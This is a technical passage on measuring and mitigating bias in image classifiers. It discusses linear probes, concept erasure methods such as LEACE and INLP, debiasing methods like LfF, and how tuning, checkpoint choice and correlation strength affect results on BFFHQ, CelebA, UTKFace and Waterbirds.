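Mertia and colleagues' results on BFFHQ give a particularly clear example of how much a head's score depends on where its weights come from. The target is age and the bias attribute is gender. Mertia and colleagues never trained the backbone on these faces. They used frozen features from a large version of CLIP and changed only the classifier on top:

| Source of the classifier's weights | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
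|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | 70.7 | 37.6 |
| Training set with 0.5% conflicting images | 90.8 | 78.0 |
| Training set with 1% conflicting images | 92.0 | 82.8 |
| Training set with 2% conflicting images | 94.3 | 87.6 |
| Training set with 5% conflicting images | 96.4 | 92.0 |

CLIP can turn text as well as images into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers. The classifier in the first row compares a photograph's vector with the vector of a text prompt for each class, and picks the class whose prompt is closer. This is equivalent to a linear head whose weights are the difference between the two text vectors. All five rows therefore show linear heads on the same image features, yet their worst-group accuracies differ by up to 54 points.

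The rows after the first show that CLIP's features can separate age from gender, though the first row alone might suggest they can't. The 37.6% can't come from the skew in BFFHQ, because the prompt classifier never used BFFHQ's training images. It may come from associations between age and gender in CLIP's own training data, or from a general lean towards "young" or "old" that the prompt classifier has no intercept to correct.

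PRISM, the text-based correction that failed on UrbanCars, works much better on BFFHQ. It raised the prompt classifier's worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 87.6% without using any of the dataset's training images.

The rise from 78.0% to 92.0% in the lower rows comes from the head's training data, because the backbone is the same. Even when only one training image in 200 is conflicting, the head still scores 78.0% on the worst group. Hwang and colleagues trained a whole network with the same share of conflicting images, and it classified only 56.2% of the conflicting faces correctly. The networks differ in size and pretraining, so the gap between these results doesn't measure the benefit of CLIP's features. But it fits the ideal-classifier model, in which a given training correlation does less harm when the features contain better evidence about the target.

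The frozen features can support higher worst-group accuracy than the trained heads in the table achieve. Mertia and colleagues' method first learns a linear transformation that separates very similar images from different classes, then fits a head to the transformed features. It reached 84.0% worst-group accuracy with 0.5% bias-conflicting images and 95.9% with 5%, using the same frozen features and no gender labels.

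High scores are stronger evidence about a representation than low scores. If one linear head does well in every group of new photographs, the features must contain enough linearly usable information about the target. If a head does badly, the information may be missing, or the head may have learned the wrong weights because of skewed data, too few images or an unsuitable penalty. Training another head on the same features with balanced data is a good check, though a second failure wouldn't prove that no good linear head exists.

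A biased head's score depends on the backbone, the training set and the fitting procedure. To compare backbones, researchers need to train each head on the same photographs with the same optimiser and penalty. To measure the effect of the training data, they need to keep the backbone and fitting procedure the same, as Mertia and colleagues did with BFFHQ.

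## If gender can be read from the features, is the classifier using it?

A gender probe was right more than 90% of the time on all six of Deng and colleagues' original backbones. This doesn't show that their hair-colour classifiers use gender, because a probe has its own weights and the classifier's head may not use the features that the probe relies on.

Suppose a representation has just two features, h for hair colour and g for gender. The hair head answers "blond" if its total is positive, and the gender probe answers "male" if its total is positive:

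| Group | h | g | Hair head: 1 × h + 0 × g | Gender probe: 0 × h + 1 × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Blond men | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other women | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Other men | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The probe is right every time, yet no change to g could ever alter the head's answer.

Chest X-rays provide a real example. An earlier study had found that a new final layer could predict a patient's race from the frozen features of a disease classifier, and concluded that such models probably use race in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, an earlier version of their 2023 paper, repeated the test on four backbones. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

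| Backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on any X-rays, and the second network was trained only on White patients, so neither could have learned race as a cue for disease. The probe scored about the same on both as on the network that could have learned it.

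Glocker and colleagues then checked whether race and sex varied along the same directions in the features as disease. They found no strong evidence that the network used race or sex, but they found an association between race and the network's outputs in some statistical tests, so they don't rule it out.

### What a weak probe can miss

A linear probe can miss gender information that is present in the features, so it doesn't fit Glocker and colleagues' comparison of the probe to a diagnostic test that catches every case but may raise false alarms. Suppose half of the men have the features (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), while half of the women have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Both genders average (0, 0), so logistic regression can do no better than guess, but a probe that multiplies the two features classifies everyone correctly.

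Even a linear head can respond to gender here. If it outputs "yes" only when the features add up to more than 1, it does so for half of the men and none of the women. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because it minimises a smooth penalty on errors rather than the number of errors. *LEACE* (2023) proves the general result that no linear predictor can beat a constant prediction under any convex loss if and only if all the groups have the same average features.

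Nonlinear probes can do much better than linear ones on face features. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, took CelebA features from four pretrained networks and equalised the average features of people with and without a chosen attribute. On new photographs, linear probes for the attribute then had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.55, averaged over 85 pairs of attributes. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90 on the same features.

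### What moves a probe's accuracy

The majority rate for gender, the score for always answering "female", is about 58% on CelebA's training photographs, but Deng and colleagues scored their probes on the test set, which has 19,962 photographs. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,767 non-blond women and 180 blond men in the test set, and a ratio of about 6.5 non-blond people to each blond one. If that ratio is for the test set, the set has about 2,480 blond women, and women make up 61% of it.

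The gender probe's 61.4% accuracy for Learning from Failure with the penalty is therefore almost exactly the majority rate. This figure is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so at least one run must have scored about 57% or less. A probe that does worse than always answering "female" may be badly fitted, in which case its low score is poor evidence that the features no longer contain gender information.

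High scores can be just as uninformative. In the same experiment, Deng and colleagues trained probes for pale skin, which few people in CelebA have. Accuracy was 95.8% on all six backbones with the penalty, as we would expect if the probes nearly always predicted "not pale".

A correlation between the attribute and the target can also raise the probe's score. On Hong and Yang's cut-down version of the blond-hair task, a probe could predict gender with 96% accuracy from hair colour alone. In the full CelebA test set, women outnumber men among both blond and non-blond people, so a probe using only hair colour could do no better than the 61% it would get by always guessing "woman".

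In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained a text classifier so that a probe would fail to detect negation words, which were correlated with the target. The probe's accuracy never fell to 50%. It levelled off at a value that depended on the strength of the correlation, as it would have even if the network had kept only the features for the target.

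The choice of layer matters too. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. Such a network keeps a separate list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus a summary token that feeds the head. They trained probes to read the count from the tokens, and also copied tokens from one image's computation into another's to see whether the answer changed:

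| Tokens | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object tokens, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The study used artificial images and a single trained network, but the mismatch held over 20 pairs of images. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, while the effect of interventions was concentrated in particular layers and largest at layer 5.

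### Fairer tests of what a probe can read

The simplest way to deal with the correlation is to probe within one target class at a time. If every photograph in the probe's training and test sets shows a blond person, the probe can't infer gender from hair colour. Using equal numbers of men and women also fixes the majority rate at 50%. In CelebA this leaves few photographs, because blond men are rare.

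A second problem is that a powerful probe may learn the attribute from the labels it receives, even if the representation doesn't present it in any convenient form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, using probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

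| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can also memorise nearly all of the random labels. Restricting its size or penalising large weights made it more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably make it more selective.

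Hewitt and Liang also found that the first layer of the language model gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective by 5.4 points.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best probe only memorises labels. This seems right, and it means selectivity mostly measures how easily the probe can memorise.

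The method has to be adapted for faces. If each photograph had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new photographs better than chance. But CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person, so one could give every person a random label, train the probe on some of their photographs and test it on the others. A probe that does well on this control can recognise individuals, and might get gender right by recognising them. Using different people in the probe's training and test sets, as He and colleagues do, prevents this.

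The untrained network in the X-ray table is a third kind of baseline, which shows how much of the attribute a probe can recover when the network has had no training. For a CelebA classifier that started from ImageNet weights, a better comparison is the same backbone before fine-tuning on CelebA. If the probe score is already high there, the skewed face data can't be the cause.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. But none of these baselines involves the classifier's head, so they can't show whether the classifier uses the property.

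### Removing a direction from the features

To test use, researchers can remove the attribute from the features and see whether the head's answers change. Let z be a photograph's list of features and v a direction of length 1 that is supposed to represent gender. Projecting out v gives

z′ = z − (v·z)v

where v·z measures how far the photograph lies along v. If the head has weights w and intercept b, its new total is

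w·z′ + b = (w·z + b) − (w·v)(v·z)

Removing v subtracts the head's weight along v times the photograph's position along v from the total. In the first example, v is (0, 1) and w is (1, 0), so w·v is zero and the total doesn't change. If the head had been h + 0.5g, removing v would have raised the total for blond women from 0.5 to 1.

The hard part is choosing v. *Null It Out* (2020) uses the weights of a linear gender probe. One projection is usually not enough, because several directions may each predict part of the attribute, so the method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a new probe on what remains, removes that probe's direction, and repeats. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection removing the difference between the two groups' averages protected word representations from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds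 of INLP, and changed the rest of the representation less.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the averages with the smallest possible average change to the features. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

z′ = z − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the average feature vector for men minus the average for women, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The fraction is a linear estimate of how male the features look. LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ, which leaves men and women with the same average.

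Erasure changes a linear head's total by w·δ times the fraction, where w·δ is the head's average total for men minus its average total for women. Erasure will therefore change the answers exactly when those averages differ, which one could learn by comparing the outputs. A head that uses only hair will also have different averages if men and women differ in hair colour, so a change after erasure doesn't show that the head uses gender.

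### When the "gender" direction contains hair colour

Deng and colleagues make the source of this problem explicit. The average features of men are a weighted average over the target classes:

μ(men) = P(blond | man) × μ(blond men) + P(not blond | man) × μ(other men)

The same is true for women, with different weights. The difference between the two averages therefore partly reflects hair colour whenever blond hair is more common in one gender.

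To see how much damage this can do, take the two-feature example again and suppose that 90% of the women and 10% of the men are blond. The average of h is 0.8 for women and −0.8 for men, so the pooled direction (men minus women) is (−1.6, 2) instead of (0, 2). Add some independent noise to each feature, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and keep the head that looks only at h:

| Group | Average total before | After removing the pooled direction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
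|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 1 | 0.12 | 97.7 | 62.3 |
| Blond men | 1 | 1.10 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| Other women | −1 | −1.10 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| Other men | −1 | −0.12 | 97.7 | 62.3 |

The head never used gender, but removing "gender" from its input lowers accuracy on the aligned groups by 35 points. It also makes the head's totals depend on gender, since blond men now score much higher than blond women. LEACE gives the same accuracies here. Within each hair colour, however, men and women differ by exactly (0, 2), and removing that direction changes none of the totals.

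Deng and colleagues' BiasFlow toolkit includes two scores that use the pooled direction. With two target classes, the *centroid score* is the squared cosine of the angle between the pooled gender direction and the line joining the average features of the two classes. It is 0 if the direction and the line are at right angles and 1 if they are parallel. In the example, the score is 0.95, although one feature holds all the hair information and the other all the gender information. If we delete the gender feature, the score rises to 1.

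Deng and colleagues observed that, during training with their penalty, the centroid score can rise towards 1 while men and women of the same hair colour move closer together. They therefore also report the squared distance between the average features of men and women within each class. Adding the penalty to ordinary training on CelebA reduced this distance from 0.090 to 0.001, yet the probe still predicted gender correctly from the features 80% of the time. One likely reason is that the distance depends on the scale of the features. A tiny difference between averages is enough for a probe if the features hardly vary in that direction.

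The *projection score* is the absolute difference between the change in accuracy for men and the change for women when the pooled direction is removed. In the example, men and women each lose 31.7 points, so the score is zero despite the loss. Just Train Twice scored 55.5 points on CelebA, so the removal affected men and women very differently. But Deng and colleagues don't report the two changes separately, so it isn't clear which gender lost accuracy or whether either gained any. They warn that a high score doesn't establish that the classifier was using gender.

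He and colleagues measured the damage on real X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube. Doctors treat the condition with these tubes, so 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE removed the tube information, the AUC of a new linear pneumothorax classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without, just as blond women did in the example. A version of LEACE that works within each diagnosis kept the AUC at 0.865.

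They also proved that no linear method can avoid this. If the target and the attribute are correlated, and the features still carry a linear signal for the target, the attribute's groups can't have the same average features both overall and within every target class. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) had modified LEACE to keep the features' covariance with the target. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that the modified version changed the AUCs of retrained linear classifiers by at most 0.009.

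The damage should be smaller for CelebA's blond-hair task. In the training set, the share of blond people is 22 percentage points higher among women than among men. In the most strongly associated third of He and colleagues' CelebA pairs, the difference averaged 23 points. For those pairs, comparisons between people who differed in the attribute accounted for a drop of only 0.03 to 0.04 in the AUC of linear classifiers after LEACE. LEACE should do far more harm on Hong and Yang's version, where the difference is 90 points.

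### Testing the test on a clean classifier

If removing a concept can hurt a classifier that never used it, a drop in accuracy doesn't prove use. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with INLP:

1. They trained a text classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so it couldn't learn to use the concept as a cue.
2. They froze the classifier and ran INLP on its features, using data in which the concept and the target were correlated.
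3. They measured the classifier's accuracy after each round.

On an artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every strength of correlation. On a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, it also fell to chance whenever the concept and the target were correlated. The classifier was not using the concept in these cases, so it would have been wrong to take the drop as evidence of use.

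Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. On the artificial task, with the concept and target agreeing in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after a few rounds. By then, changing the concept in the text shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. This happens because, as in the hair example, the probe puts some weight on features of the target. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can do so even if the concept's own features are enough for the probe to reach perfect accuracy.

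A similar control would be easy to run on CelebA. A researcher could train a hair-colour classifier on photographs of women only, then apply the same removal to both this classifier and the one being tested, and compare the drops. The women-only classifier might still respond to features that vary with gender, such as hair length, but it can't have learned that men are rarely blond.

### Starting from the classifier's decisions

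Another option is to first find which features drive the classifier's answers, then check whether they represent gender. Vitry and colleagues break a classifier's features into a small number of recurring visual patterns. For each photograph the classifier got wrong, they calculate how the features would have to change to correct the mistake. A pattern is suspicious if the corrections tend to add it to photographs of blond people the classifier missed and remove it from photographs of people it wrongly called blond.

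On CelebA, the suspicious patterns correlated only weakly with the gender labels, averaging 0.16 against 0.12 for the other patterns. Yet suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points. The classifier may have been using something narrower than gender, such as a hairstyle, though Vitry and colleagues also suspect that their method has trouble capturing gender as a single pattern.

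Language models show a comparable mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied a probe that predicts from a model's features whether a statement is true. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing equally large features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

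Researchers can also test whether a classifier uses an attribute by changing how it is trained. Brown and colleagues gave each of their X-ray networks a second output that predicted age, and adjusted how that output influenced the backbone. A positive setting made the backbone encode age more strongly, and a negative one made it discard age information. They trained 125 networks on each version of the data and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age.

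The correlation between encoding and unequal errors was strong in the skewed data (0.67), weak in the original data (0.22), and not statistically significant in the balanced data. The same test also suggested a shortcut in networks that detect an enlarged heart, where stronger encoding of race correlated with larger differences between Black and White patients (0.47). This is better evidence of use than any single probe score, but it describes a way of training networks and can't establish whether a particular trained classifier uses the attribute.

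Deng and colleagues' results include a rough equivalent for faces, because they tried their penalty at several strengths. With ordinary training on CelebA, these are the worst-group accuracies from a single run at each setting:

| Strength of the penalty | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 38.3 | 48.9 | 55.6 | 61.1 | 64.4 |

We would expect the steady rise if the classifier had been using gender and the penalty made that harder. But the paper doesn't report a gender probe for each penalty strength, and the penalty also made lipstick and heavy makeup much harder to read from the features, so the classifier could have been using those instead.

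## How much do tuning and the strength of the correlation change the result?

How well Deng and colleagues' penalty works depends on its strength. Most debiasing methods have settings like this, called *hyperparameters*, which the developer has to choose. The developer also chooses which *checkpoint*, a copy of the network saved during training, to test. The strength of the training correlation is a setting of the benchmark, and a method that helps at one correlation strength can do harm at another.

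Lee and colleagues studied the effects of both tuning and the strength of the correlation. They compared nine methods, including ordinary training, on coloured digits, photographs of people's actions, bird photographs with misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) and BFFHQ. For most of these datasets they made five versions, in which between 0.5% and 20% of the training images are bias-conflicting. The earlier studies they surveyed went no higher than 5%.

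Every BFFHQ version has 18,000 training faces, so only the mix changes. The target is age and the bias attribute is gender. These are the accuracies on 1,000 conflicting test faces, averaged over five runs:

| Method | 0.5% conflicting | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.8 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 80.3 | 92.9 |
| LNL | 53.3 | 57.3 | 69.2 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| EnD | 51.6 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
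| HEX | 52.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 81.5 | 92.8 |
| ReBias | 54.5 | 63.0 | 73.6 | 85.0 | 94.4 |
| SoftCon | 53.4 | 58.9 | 68.5 | 82.5 | 93.0 |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | 52.5 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 81.4 |
| DisEnt | 46.8 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 78.9 | 89.3 |
| BiasEnsemble | 47.9 | 63.1 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 90.5 |

HEX and ReBias are designed for colour and texture biases. DisEnt is the feature-swapping method from 2021, and BiasEnsemble is a way of improving methods like LfF. The last three methods in the table train without bias labels or assuming a particular kind of bias.

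The strength of the training correlation matters much more than the choice of method here. Ordinary training gains 44 points from left to right, while the best and worst methods in any column are at most 16 points apart.

On bias-conflicting accuracy, LfF beats ordinary training by 3.7 points at 0.5% and loses by 11.6 points at 20%. The lead could be partly luck, since LfF's score has a standard deviation of 3.6 points between runs, but the loss is too large for that. At 0.5%, LfF also has lower bias-aligned accuracy, about 93.6% compared with 98.1% for ordinary training. Its unbiased accuracy is lower at every strength of correlation, though only by 0.4 points at 0.5%.

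On the coloured digits, when 0.5% of the images are conflicting, LfF classifies 59.1% of the conflicting digits correctly, compared with 27.0% for ordinary training. When 20% are conflicting, LfF is two percentage points less accurate than ordinary training.

### Why LfF can do worse than ordinary training

LfF trains two networks together, and the first is meant to be biased. Hwang and colleagues explain that the first network's loss function multiplies the usual gradient for each image by p^q, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. They set q to 0.7. An image with p = 0.9 then keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the network learns mainly from images it already classifies well.

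The second network is the one that people test. It gives each training image the weight

weight = loss₁ / (loss₁ + loss₂)

where loss₁ and loss₂ are the two networks' ordinary losses on that image. If the first network has a loss of 2 and the second a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.8.

Giving large weights to the images that are hard for the first network works if most of those images are bias-conflicting. But when a fifth of the training images are bias-conflicting, the first network can learn many of them too. The large weights then go to the images that are still hard for it, which might be blurred or mislabelled faces.

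Hwang and colleagues measured how accurately the first network's output identifies the bias attribute. On an artificial dataset, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 55.6% as the share of conflicting images rose from 0.5% to 5%. On BFFHQ it was 51.1% even at 0.5%, about the same as guessing between two genders. That may be why LfF gains so little on BFFHQ.

Weakening LfF's first network can improve the accuracy of its second. Lee and colleagues replaced the first network, a ResNet-18, with a simple three-layer network. On BFFHQ, the second network's unbiased accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.5%, and its conflicting accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.6%. The starting figures match those for the version of BFFHQ with 1% conflicting images. Ordinary training has an unbiased accuracy of 78.1% on that version, so this one change moved LfF from below ordinary training to above it.

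### How much of the change is unavoidable?

Even an ideal classifier would do worse on conflicting faces as they became rarer in training. The model from earlier gives a rough idea of how much worse. Setting m to 1.9, so that the ideal gap matches the real one at 20%, gives these results:

| Conflicting share in training | Ordinary training, conflicting accuracy | Ordinary training, gap | Ideal classifier, conflicting accuracy | Ideal classifier, gap |
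|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.9 | 5.1 | 93.8 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 80.3 | 18.2 | 87.0 | 12.7 |
| 2% | 64.3 | 34.3 | 80.9 | 18.9 |
| 1% | 57.3 | 41.6 | 75.5 | 24.4 |
| 0.5% | 48.8 | 49.4 | 69.4 | 30.6 |

By this estimate, about three fifths of the gap at 0.5% would exist even if the network made the best possible use of gender. The rest could arise because the network relies too much on gender, or because it learns worse cues for age than the ideal classifier uses. The ideal classifier is given the exact relationship between faces and age, whereas a real network has to learn it from the photographs, with only 90 conflicting faces in the training set.

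### Varying the correlation on UTKFace

About 9% of the images in Hong and Yang's UTKFace training sets are conflicting. That is between Lee and colleagues' 5% and 20%, where LfF did badly on BFFHQ. Hwang and colleagues, who followed Hong and Yang's design, found the same problem on UTKFace. These are unbiased accuracies:

| Target | Bias attribute | Ordinary training | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
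| Gender | Age | 74.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Age | Gender | 92.0 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| Race | Gender | 77.7 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Gender | Race | 88.7 | 77.8 | 82.0 |

The two methods score between 4 and 11 points below ordinary training, which does nothing about the bias. Poor tuning may explain some of this gap, because Hwang and colleagues left the competing methods at their default settings and acknowledged that the best values could differ. But Lee and colleagues did tune LfF, and its unbiased accuracy at 5% on BFFHQ was still 10.9 points below ordinary training.

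Other UTKFace experiments use much weaker correlations. In *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained gender classifiers on 10,000 faces, half of them White. One of the two ethnic groups had two, three or four times as many men as women, and the other had the reverse ratio. The training correlation was therefore 67%, 75% or 80%. They tested on balanced groups.

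FSCL is a contrastive loss that pushes a face away only from faces with the same bias attribute and a different target, so recognising the bias attribute doesn't help reduce the loss. A variant, FSCL+, also gives the groups equal weight. As the correlation grew, the equalized odds difference increased, and so did FSCL+'s advantage over the other methods. The paper reports similar conclusions with age as the bias attribute, split at 35.

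Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, also used gender as the target and ethnicity as the bias attribute. They varied the probability of being male given ethnicity from 0.3 to 0.9, and their method's accuracy advantage over ordinary training widened as this probability rose. But if the other ethnic group has the opposite proportions, 0.5 means no correlation and 0.3 is as strong as 0.7 in the other direction, so a higher probability doesn't always mean stronger bias.

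Their method resembles BAdd. It supplies an artificial feature that encodes the bias attribute during training, then replaces it with a neutral value at test time. In a separate comparison on UTKFace, four established methods had lower balanced accuracy than ordinary training. The table also includes domain-independent training and their own method:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
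|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 74.2 | 27.9 |
| LNL | 87.3 | 19.1 |
| MFD | 87.8 | 13.7 |
| FSCL | 87.0 | 1.7 |
| Domain-independent | 89.8 | 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 91.1 | 1.0 |

Adversarial debiasing and LNL, which both train the backbone to make a predictor of the bias attribute fail, do worse than ordinary training on both accuracy and equalized odds difference. FSCL is 1.5 points less accurate than ordinary training but nearly eliminates the equalized odds difference, so whether it is worse overall depends on what the classifier is for.

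### Choosing a checkpoint

Deng and colleagues report an extreme case of how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. They trained a blond-hair classifier with Just Train Twice and their penalty at strength 30. Worst-group accuracy was 0% when they chose the checkpoint by average validation accuracy and 73.9% when they chose it by worst-group accuracy. This result comes from a single random seed, so it doesn't show how often such a large gap occurs.

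A network can score 0% on the worst group because that group is so small. Only 182 of the 19,867 photographs in CelebA's validation set show blond men. A network that gets all of them wrong loses 0.9 points of average accuracy, which it can easily make up on other groups.

Lee and colleagues proposed the *Align-Conflict score* to avoid this kind of choice. It is the harmonic mean of aligned accuracy A and conflicting accuracy C on the validation set:

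Align-Conflict score = 2 × A × C / (A + C)

The validation set for the most skewed version of BFFHQ has 1,990 aligned faces and 10 conflicting ones. Suppose a developer has to choose between two checkpoints:

| | Aligned faces correct | Conflicting faces correct | Average accuracy | Align-Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 1,980 (99.5%) | 4 (40%) | 99.2 | 57.1 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 1,940 (97.5%) | 7 (70%) | 97.4 | 81.5 |

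The first checkpoint has the better average accuracy, and the second has the better Align-Conflict score. However, the score is sensitive to single predictions because there are so few conflicting faces. If the first checkpoint had got one more of them right, its score would have been 66.6.

The score equals unbiased accuracy minus a penalty for the alignment gap, two measures from earlier sections. If U is the average of A and C, the score is U − (A − C)² / (4U). For Hong and Yang's ordinarily trained network, with age as the bias attribute, U is 72.3 and the gap is 51.6, so the score is 63.1.

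Lee and colleagues chose settings and checkpoints for all nine methods in both ways. These are the conflicting accuracies on the test set, averaged over the methods:

| Dataset | Conflicting share in training | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by Align-Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 24.3 | 35.2 |
| Coloured digits | 20% | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 51.1 | 51.3 |
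| BFFHQ | 5% | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| BFFHQ | 20% | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 33.3 | 52.1 |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 65.1 | 69.9 |

The 18.8-point gain on Waterbirds exceeds most differences between methods on BFFHQ. Some of it came at the expense of bias-aligned accuracy, since unbiased accuracy rose by only 5.6 points, from 60.8% to 66.4%. On BFFHQ the choice hardly matters at 0.5%. This may be because ten conflicting validation faces are too few to tell good checkpoints from bad ones, but Waterbirds has only six such images at 0.5% and gained the most.

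Lee and colleagues compared the harmonic mean only with average accuracy, so the comparison also doesn't show that it is necessary. Any score that weights the two halves equally, such as unbiased accuracy, might have done just as well.

A useless network can also get a high Align-Conflict score if one class is larger than the other. SoftCon's unbiased accuracy on Waterbirds is oddly constant, between 77.7% and 78.0% at every strength of correlation. About 78% of the birds in the standard Waterbirds test set are landbirds, so a network that always answered "landbird" would get roughly that accuracy on both the aligned and the conflicting images, with no alignment gap and an Align-Conflict score of 78. The ordinarily trained network at 0.5% gets 91.2% of the aligned images and 37.2% of the conflicting ones right, for a score of only 52.8.

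Lee and colleagues don't report accuracy by type of bird, so it is only a suspicion that SoftCon gave every bird image the same answer in some settings. It can't have done so at 20%, where its bias-conflicting accuracy was 68.0%. On BFFHQ's evenly mixed test faces, giving every image the same answer would score only 50%.

### Tuning with labels that the method claims not to need

Calculating the Align-Conflict score requires knowing which validation images are bias-conflicting, a limitation that Lee and colleagues admit. LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble train without bias labels, but all three relied on them for tuning in this comparison.

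Tuning with bias labels from the validation set is common and contentious. Just Train Twice, for example, gives extra weight to the images that a first network misclassifies. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) points out that the method relies on these labels to decide when to stop training the first network and how much extra weight to use. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the bias-conflicting images and classifies them correctly, so they get no extra weight.

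One defence is that labelling a small validation set takes much less work than labelling all the training images. Lee and colleagues make this argument for their score. It also seems reasonable to ask how well a method can do when properly tuned.

But a developer who has those labels can do more with them than tuning. Vitry and colleagues list published results for several methods on CelebA's blond-hair task, along with the labels each one needs:

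| Method | Where it needs bias labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 43.4 |
| Vitry and colleagues' method | Nowhere | 53.8 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 81.1 |
| DFR | Validation set | 88.3 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation sets | 88.9 |

Just Train Twice and DFR need labels on the same validation photographs. DFR uses them to train a new head, which is faster than training a second network and gives a better score. So if those labels are available, it is fairer to compare a method tuned on them with DFR than with ordinary training. If they aren't available, perhaps because nobody knows what the bias is, a user couldn't have obtained the tuned result.

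Tuning without attribute labels is hard because the validation set usually has the same correlation as the training set. In the ideal-classifier model with m = 1 and a training correlation of 90%, a perfectly debiased network would have accuracy nine points lower on such a set than a network that uses age.

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) argues that if any setting makes a debiasing method behave like ordinary training, average validation accuracy will tend to select that setting. In the paper's example, the selected model has no better worst-group accuracy than an ordinarily trained one. The paper calls the drop in performance from choosing settings without group labels the "Price of Unawareness". It also averages a method's worst-group accuracy over many settings, which shows how well the method does when nobody can pick the best one.

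*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) suggests replacing the group labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. It sorts the validation images by true label and biased prediction, which gives four cells when there are two classes. The selection score is either the average accuracy over the cells or the lowest accuracy in any cell.

In the men-and-girls case, a classifier that relied entirely on age would put the boys in the cell "male, predicted female" and the women in "female, predicted male", so the cells would match the real groups exactly. But if the biased classifier also uses other cues, the cells will mix conflicting faces with aligned ones that are just hard to classify. LfF's biased network on BFFHQ would be a poor basis for this score because its output carried almost no information about gender.

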